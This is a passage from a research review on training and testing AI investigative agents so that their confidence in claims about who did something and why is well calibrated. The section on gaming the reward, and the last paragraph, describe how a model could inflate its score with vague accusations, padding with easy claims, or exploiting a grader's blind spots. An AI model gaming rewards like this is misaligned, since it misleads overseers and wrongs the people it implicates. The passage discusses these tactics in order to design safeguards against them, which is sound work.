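The logarithm gives rare successes much more weight. If the model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, the first term multiplies the effect of each success by about 100, so training still encourages a model that nearly always abstains to attempt answers. The researchers trained Qwen models on mathematics with instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses, each with its own value of *c*.

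On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's errors from 79.1% of questions to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. GracefulRL also gave more correct answers and fewer errors than RLCR with a cut-off on RLCR's stated probabilities. GracefulRL's caution generalized to unanswerable questions in history, medicine and other fields, where the F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.47 under a bolder instruction to 0.68 under the most cautious one. In the game Minesweeper, rewarding safe play also raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4%.

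The cautious model still guessed a lot on AIME. It must have abstained on at least 73% of the questions, but at most two thirds of the answers it gave were correct, even though its value of *c* was 0.8. The logarithm may be part of the reason, since it somewhat encourages the model to attempt even questions it has little chance of answering correctly. Extra guesses can do much more harm in an investigation than in mathematics, because a guess about who ran the websites could ruin a company. Arora and colleagues did not test agents on long tasks such as research.

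### Training compared with prompts and separate checkers

Developers would save a lot of effort if asking a model to consider its uncertainty were enough to calibrate its claims. The table compares calibration errors for this approach, training, and separate methods that leave the original model unchanged. The last two rows come from *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, in which Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on trivia with two different rewards.

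| Test | Prompt | Training | Separate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, same task | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.07 (second model) |
| RLCR, six new tasks | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.24 (second model) |
| LoVEC, biographies | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.30 (agreement between several answers) |
| Jenane and colleagues, trivia | 0.34 | 0.16 (Brier reward); 0.07 (agreement reward) | Not tested |
| Jenane and colleagues, mathematics (new task) | 0.22 | 0.33 (Brier reward); 0.03 (agreement reward) | Not tested |

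Prompting alone did poorly in all of these comparisons, but training did not always do better. Jenane and colleagues trained a model with a Brier reward, and it was worse calibrated on mathematics than the untrained model with a prompt. Unlike RLCR, that training held the answers fixed and rewarded only the confidence estimate, which may explain why it generalized less well. For their better reward, they measured how much several answers to a question differed in meaning, used questions with known answers to convert this measure into a probability, and rewarded the model for stating a similar probability.

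Both trained models were about equally good at ranking their mathematics answers, with an AUROC of 0.67, but the Brier-trained model's numbers were on the wrong scale. A developer can correct that fairly easily with a sample of cases whose answers are known, but such a sample is difficult to assemble for accusations.

Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge answers. It did almost as well as RLCR on calibration and was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but it requires running two large models instead of one. Zhang and colleagues found that LoVEC's scores ranked sentences better when combined with LUQ, so the approaches can complement each other.

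An AI investigator probably needs both calibration training and separate checks. Training can improve the probabilities it reports for dozens of small claims, which would be slow to check one by one. The few claims that name someone still need a separate check against new evidence.

### Two ways to game the reward

A point for correctness stops a model from earning credit with deliberate falsehoods, but the model could still raise its score by making its claims vague. "Company A had links to the websites" might be 95% likely because the company and the websites share a hosting provider. Under RLCR, that claim would earn 0.90 on average, compared with 0.32 for claiming with 57% confidence that company A ran the websites. Many readers would take "had links to" as an accusation, so the model would earn more for a statement that is harder to disprove and almost as damaging.

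CURE partly guards against this by requiring claims to be objective, self-contained and checkable. The sentence about links could still pass, because a hosting record supports it. A stricter rule would require the agent to say what the link is, for example "The websites and company A use the same hosting provider." That version is just as likely to be true and does not imply that the company was responsible.

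A model can also leave out the hard claims. Under CURE's reward, a claim at 98% confidence earns 0.38 points on average, so an agent could write a separate sentence about each of the forty websites, earn about 15 points, and never mention who ran them. The penalty for each claim discourages padding with doubtful claims, but not with easy ones. CURE checks that claims are relevant, but claims about the websites would pass. Liu and Wang also measure how many of the facts in a reference list an answer covers, which would reveal the omission in a test, but the reward doesn't include that measure.

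If an agent leaves out a claim instead of explicitly abstaining, readers cannot tell whether it investigated the question. CURE removes claims below a chosen probability before it writes the final answer, so a report on the websites might not mention who ran them. To prevent this, a developer could fix the questions in advance and require an answer to each, even if it is only "we have not established who ran the websites". The reward for a well-supported name would also have to be higher than the reward for abstaining, or the agent would avoid the difficult judgments that analysts have a duty to make.

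### No direct training on culprits or motives

No published experiment appears to train a model specifically to calibrate claims about who was responsible for an event or what they intended. The studies above mostly use trivia, mathematics, science and biographies, where a grader can look up or calculate the answer. Some of the questions are about who did something, but their answers are settled, recorded facts.

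The nearest work on "attribution", *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), addresses a different problem, whether models can report what influenced their own answers, such as a suggestion from the user. Eleven leading models scored at most 0.66 on user suggestions, where guessing would score 0.50. An agent with this weakness might not be able to tell an editor whether a newspaper's accusation had affected its conclusion about company A.

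That study also gives a reason to doubt that training on easy claims would be enough. Four open models improved after training on comparisons between answers that depended on a piece of information and answers that merely agreed with it. But training only on user suggestions made the models less accurate about other kinds of information. Training on several kinds partly carried over to new ones. If calibration behaves similarly, an agent trained on dates and places could become worse at judging who was responsible.

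Existing methods could also mislabel accusations. LoVEC and CURE label a claim by checking it against web pages. If twenty newspapers have repeated an accusation against company A, such a checker would probably label it true, and the training would reward the agent for stating it with high confidence. The labels would have to come from a more reliable source than published agreement, such as cases that investigators later resolved or that researchers constructed with a known culprit.

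## How to build a test that scores each level of claim

A developer who wants an agent to keep events, actors and intentions apart needs a test that scores each separately, but no such test appears to exist. Palmieri and colleagues found no paper in their survey that showed a model fully meeting a professional standard for verified intelligence, which requires traceable sources, calibrated confidence, disclosure of disagreements between sources, and review by an analyst. But several people have tried to grade AI by Directive 203, and other researchers have built parts that a better test could use.

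### Grading AI by intelligence standards

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) presents an early attempt, known as MAST, which rates AI systems from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. The paper includes "notional" scorecards for three existing tools but does not test whether different raters would agree. The scores mostly describe a tool's features. For example, WATCHMAN received a 3 for analysis of alternatives because it lists its top 20 assessments, even though the correct one may not be among them.

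Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested the MAST scorecard with 23 US intelligence analysts. They built two versions of a program that summarises documents, one with many of the features MAST rewards and one with few. Each analyst used one version to look for a terrorist threat in news documents from an invented city, some of which were red herrings, then wrote 250 words on the planned activity and the group behind it.

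The analysts rated the fuller version higher on MAST, at 27.8 out of 36 compared with 19.9 for the basic version. But the reports they wrote with it scored lower, at 2.82 out of 5 compared with 3.33, though the difference could easily be chance in such a small group. In a larger experiment with 146 airport security officers and a face-matching tool, accuracy was 75% with the basic version and only 77% with the fuller one, which could also be chance. In both experiments, people who gave a tool a higher MAST rating also trusted it more. A good scorecard could therefore make an editor more willing to believe an accusation that is no more likely to be true.

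John Borek and Seth Marcotte used ODNI's rating scale to compare writing by Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with that of human analysts, according to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026). The models struggled to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgments. They did best at considering alternatives, staying relevant and arguing clearly. An accusation depends heavily on the skills the models struggled with, but a grade for each standard can't show whether a report was wrong about the culprit or the motive.

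Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a proposed research question from a US Air Force unit about how to verify that a model meets the directive's requirements for objectivity, political independence and traceable sources. It reports no measurements.

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024, Harvard's Belfer Center) turns standards 3 and 4 into testable criteria. In one example, a surveillance team sees a suspected spy drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. An AI tool should list these facts before it calls the driving evasive, and cite a source on what evasive driving looks like. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusions. McMahon recommends an experiment but does not report one.

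McMahon also proposed amending the directive so that analysts who use AI must rely on their own judgment and be able to explain it. A May 2026 article in The Cipher Brief noted that a recent intelligence directive on AI partly addresses the gap in the standards, but argued that more work was needed.

### Dividing a report into claims

The design that follows combines parts of these and other studies. It is a synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

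For each case, the developer gives the agent a fixed set of documents (the case file) and asks what happened, who did it and why. The agent writes a report and fills in a record for each claim. The record below is for a version of the forty-websites case in which the case file includes a payment from company A's account for the servers.

| Level | Claim | Documents | Probability | Main alternative |
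|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Forty websites published the same forged document within an hour | Page captures, archive copies, official record | 98% | The document is genuine and the official record is wrong |
| Actor | Company A ran the websites | Payment record, hosting records, comments in the code | 97% | Another operator |
| Intent | If company A ran the websites, it wanted to sway the election | Times of the posts | 60% | Advertising income |

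Fixed questions stop an agent from skipping the hard ones, but graders still have to read the whole report. An agent could enter "not established" in the record and then write about "company A's campaign" in the text, and graders should count that phrase as an accusation.

For each claim, graders first decide whether the cited documents bear on it. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) uses four labels that would suit this step. Evidence can favour a claim, challenge it, leave it unresolved, or have the "wrong target", meaning it concerns a different question. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before an experiment. That supports comparing the schools' later sixth-grade results but is irrelevant to ninth-grade results. Similarly, a payment record favours the claim that company A ran the websites but has the wrong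 target for the claim about its motive.

The test then scores support and truth separately. To score support, graders read only the case file and decide whether it justifies the claim. To score truth, the developer checks the claim against an answer the agent never saw. An agent that names company A because of a shared hosting provider has overclaimed, even if company A turns out to be responsible. If it names company A because of a convincing forged payment record, the claim is supported but false, and the agent should lose points only for truth. An agent that repeatedly overclaims needs more restraint, while one that repeatedly accepts forged evidence may need better ways to detect it.

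### Paired case files

An agent can give the right answer without using the evidence, for example because it recognises the case or because most cases in the test have a culprit. To detect this, the developer can make two versions of a case file that differ in one document and check whether the agent changes the right claims.

The table shows what should happen in the forty-websites case. Its probabilities continue the earlier invented calculation, in which company A was 38% likely to be responsible before anyone found the payment record. The record is 50 times as likely to exist if company A ran the websites as if somebody else did, but that ratio falls to two if company A resells hosting to customers.

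| Change to the case file | Event | Company A ran the websites | Political motive, if company A ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 97% | 60% |
| An unrelated invoice replaces the payment record | 98% | 38% | 60% |
| A new contract shows that company A resells hosting | 98% | 55% | 60% |
| The payment record has different wording but the same meaning | 98% | 97% | 60% |
| The file contains a second copy of a newspaper article | 98% | 97% | 60% |
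| New server settings show the document only in marginal districts, without advertisements | 98% | 97% | 90% |

When the payment record disappears, the agent should stop naming company A but still report the forgery. Its estimate of the motive should stay at 60% because that estimate already assumes that company A was responsible. The probability of the whole accusation, motive included, should fall from 57% to 22%. If the agent lowers all its probabilities, it has only become more cautious in general, without understanding what the record showed.

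Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, built a similar test from 40 reading-comprehension questions. Each question came with four sets of documents. One contained the answer, one added irrelevant passages, one left the answer out, and one added a passage that contradicted it. A model succeeded only if it answered correctly with the right source for the first two sets, declined to answer for the third, and reported the conflict in the fourth.

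Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 model gave correct answers 74% of the time under two different prompts. With the simpler prompt, it succeeded on all four versions of a question 50% of the time. When it had to decide first whether the evidence was sufficient, missing or in conflict, that rate fell to 15%, mostly because it reported conflicts where evidence was missing. The accuracy of its answers would not have revealed this problem. On the same four-version measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38% to 10%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 85–88% with either prompt. The result suggests that the record should have separate entries for "no evidence" and "conflicting evidence", since an editor would respond to them differently.

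Deswal's questions had short factual answers, and the correct response to a contradiction was always to report it. But an investigator often has to decide which source is better, so the test also needs some conflicts that the agent can resolve. For example, a bank's own record of a payment should usually outweigh a blog post that denies it.

Removing the payment record doesn't remove the evidence of the payment if a newspaper article in the file also describes it. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) addresses this by removing all the evidence an answer depends on. It also adds a version in which the edited document supports a different answer. For the websites, a developer could replace company A with company B throughout the file. An agent that still named company A would be relying on memory.

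Removing the record also shortens the file and moves the text that followed the record. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) warns that such changes can affect a model's output. Replacing the record with an unrelated invoice of the same length avoids most of this problem.

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a trained agent changed its answer in 8% of cases when researchers reworded the evidence without changing its meaning. A developer should therefore include reworded files in the test and run each version several times. Otherwise, a random change in the answer could look like a correct response to the missing payment record.

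The way evidence is presented can change a model's decision to investigate. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested how four leading models decided whether to look for evidence of a safety problem. It changed one factor at a time in selected cases and counted the decisions that moved in a direction specified beforehand. Presenting diffuse background evidence as the discovery of a report changed 48–80% of the decisions. A developer should therefore keep the format of a case file fixed and write down the expected changes before running the agent.

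The duplicate article tests for double counting. In a similar check by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost the same estimates whether a repeated report was an exact copy or a paraphrase. But the researchers had told the models how the reports were related, which an agent would have to work out for itself.

### A worked scoring table

An agent could avoid every false accusation by always answering "not established". The test therefore needs both files where the evidence warrants an accusation and files where it does not, and the developer has to count missed accusations as well as false ones.

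Suppose a test has ten case files with different evidence about the websites. A claim is warranted if the documents justify a probability of at least 90%, although a developer might reasonably demand more before the agent names anyone. For intent, the Brier score measures how accurately the agent predicts whether the operator, whoever it was, wanted to sway the election, because that question has a true answer in every invented case. The agent must state a probability even when it declines to make a claim. In this example, it states 90% for each claim it makes and 30% each time it answers "not established".

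| Level | Files where the claim is warranted | Overclaims | Missed warranted claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 8 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 0.07 |
| Actor | 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.23 |
| Intent | 3 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 0.31 |
| All | 15 | 8 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0.20 |

At the actor level, the agent names company A in seven files and is right in five. Four of the five correct names are warranted. The fifth is a lucky guess, so it counts as an overclaim even though it improves the Brier score. In the three files where the agent names nobody, company A is responsible once. The total penalty is 5 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.09 = 2.34, which gives a Brier score of 0.23 over the ten files.

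The overall score of 0.20 is better than the 0.25 an agent would get by always answering 50%. But the score for intent is much worse than 0.25, and the score for actors is only slightly better. A developer who saw only the bottom row would miss this.

An agent that always answered "not established" would make no overclaims but miss all 15 warranted claims, while one that always accused would miss none but overclaim 15 times. Combining the two counts into one score would require deciding how many missed culprits are as bad as one false accusation. A newspaper and a police force might reasonably decide this differently, so it is better to publish both counts.

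Ten files are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but not to judge an agent. With three overclaims in six files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. To show that an agent makes unfounded accusations in fewer than 1% of cases where no accusation is warranted, a developer would need to test it on about 300 unrelated cases of that kind, and it would have to accuse no one in any of them. Ten versions of one case would not count as ten unrelated cases, because an agent that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand the others.

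### Where the correct answers come from

It is usually easy to establish what happened, but developers need other sources to establish who did it and why. Each source of answers has its own bias.

Court findings come from a public process in which the accused can respond. But prosecutors choose cases they expect to win, often with telephone records or bank data that open-source investigators can't obtain. A collection of convictions would therefore teach an agent that suspects are usually guilty. Adding acquittals wouldn't by itself correct this, because a court may acquit someone who committed the act. Courts also decide the kind of intent the law requires, such as whether a person knew a statement was false, and may never need to decide why the person made it.

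Admissions can settle who did something, but some people confess falsely under pressure and others boast, as the Russian operators in OpenAI's October report did. Admissions are usually weaker evidence of motive, because someone who can no longer deny an act still has a reason to call it a mistake.

Leaked messages and opened archives can reveal motives that nobody admitted at the time. But they tend to concern famous cases, which a model may remember from training, and they can take decades to appear. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes a British attempt in 1951 to check 36 past assessments of communist intentions. Reviewers judged 25 "proved correct", 3 incorrect and 8 "not yet proved incorrect". The success rate is 89% without the eight unresolved assessments and 69% if they count as failures.

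The British reviewers admitted that some of the assessments were vague enough to allow a wide margin of error. They also noted that their colleagues had completely missed the Berlin Blockade and North Korea's attack on the South. Checking only the claims in past reports would have overlooked those failures. ODNI's graders avoid the problem by not grading accuracy. According to Riehle, they apply every tradecraft standard except the eighth, which requires accurate judgments.

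Expert panels can judge how well a claim is supported when nobody knows the truth, but panelists may have political or professional loyalties. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 reports that it said did not meet standards for tradecraft and political independence. A presidential advisory board had selected them from hundreds, and an internal review agreed. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, examined one of the reports, on women's role in white supremacist violence, and argued that its analysis was strong and that the retractions were themselves political. A developer could reduce this bias by replacing real names and parties in the case file and by recording the panel's disagreements instead of forcing a consensus.

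With invented cases, the developer knows who did it and why, and can create as many paired versions as needed. The weakness is that the developer also decides how culprits behave. If every guilty company in the test pays for its servers from its own account, the agent may learn to look for a payment record and little else.

Using AI to write the cases can narrow their range further. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a study of reports by security analysts, found no public collection of such reports, so it used a model to generate many. An automated filter discarded those it scored as poor, and people then chose ten. A similar filter might remove the confusing, badly written documents that make real investigations difficult.

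Invented cases seem best for most of the test because only they have reliable answers about motives. Real cases can then show whether the results hold on messier evidence. The real cases should include some that ended with no culprit, and preferably some that became public after the model's training ended.

### Whether graders agree

In the Melbourne experiment, different people gave the same intelligence report quite different scores. Narrower questions may reduce this disagreement. Kong and Li's two reviewers gave the same label to 95 of 98 items, and Deswal's two reviewers agreed on whether the evidence was sufficient in more than 99% of cases. *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025) asked two experts to assess whole AI-written reports on conflict situations, and their agreement was only 0.54 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The narrower tasks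 also used shorter texts, so graders will probably disagree more on a folder of bank records and chat messages.

Small faults in the instructions can also make graders disagree. Deswal's reviewers agreed only 74% of the time on whether an answer and its citation were valid, mainly because they could mark a case with conflicting evidence as either "unclear" or "not applicable". People grading accusations would need clear rules for similar cases, such as a claim that cites one good document and one irrelevant one.

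AI graders are cheaper, and intelligence agencies are interested in them. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director as saying that AI will help "compare drafts against tradecraft standards". In the study of conflict reports, however, GPT-4o greatly overrated both its own reports and Llama 3's, and its own slightly more. Human experts gave GPT-4o's reports 62% of the available points for relevance and completeness, and Llama 3's 64%. GPT-4o gave them 100% and 93%. The experts did prefer GPT-4o's reports in 76% of direct comparisons, so part of the seven-point gap may reflect real quality. Still, a developer should not use the same model to write and grade accusations.

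A grader's accuracy can also vary from question to question. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on marking students' reports about a security incident. Google's Gemma 3 was right 97% of the time on a criterion about disabling a phishing site, but 69% on one about incident reports. An AI grader that was equally uneven on investigations might check dates very well but often miss unsupported motives. Developers should therefore report the grader's agreement with people separately for events, actors and intentions.

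Specific instructions can improve AI grading. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), a marking guide reduced the average error of OpenAI's model from 0.184 to 0.132. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes prompts that limit an AI judge to a fixed list of facts about the system when it assesses a security report. A case file could serve as that list, so the grader would have no reason to accept an accusation because it had read it elsewhere.

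The developer could also test the grader by inserting errors into a sound report, such as deleting "suspected" from one sentence and changing "published" to "planted" in another, and measuring how often the grader notices each change. The grader should see unaltered reports too, since one that objects to everything would catch every inserted error.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, asks developers to name the model that graded the answers, describe its instructions, and state whether they compared its grades with those of human graders and how well they agreed. The same details would help readers judge a test of accusations.

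### Using the scores in training

A developer could reward an agent for its results at each level with the formulas already used to train calibrated models. With paired files, the developer could also reward the agent for changing only the right claims. The agent would gain points for lowering the probability for company A when the payment record was removed, but would lose some of those points if it also withdrew its finding about the forgery.

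Requiring perfect results on every version of a case would be a good test but probably a poor training reward for a weak model. With the longer prompt, Llama got all four versions right for only 10% of Deswal's questions, so it would rarely receive a reward and would have little to learn from. Partial credit for each claim would give it more guidance, and the developer could keep the strict score for testing.

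The test files should also differ from the training files in more than names. Kong and Li trained simple classifiers on models' internal states to recognise which question a piece of evidence addressed. For one model, they left out each type of evidence in turn, then tested the classifier on the type it had not seen. The classifier got both halves right for 21 of 49 pairs, the same number as when it had seen every type. A developer could leave payment records out of training and use them only in the test. An agent that handled them correctly would be more likely to handle a type of evidence that nobody had anticipated.

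An agent trained on an AI grader's scores may learn to write what the grader overlooks, such as vague accusations that use "linked to". Human graders should therefore regularly score a random sample of reports whose scores are not used in training. If the AI grader's scores keep rising while the human scores do not, the developer should stop training and correct the grader.
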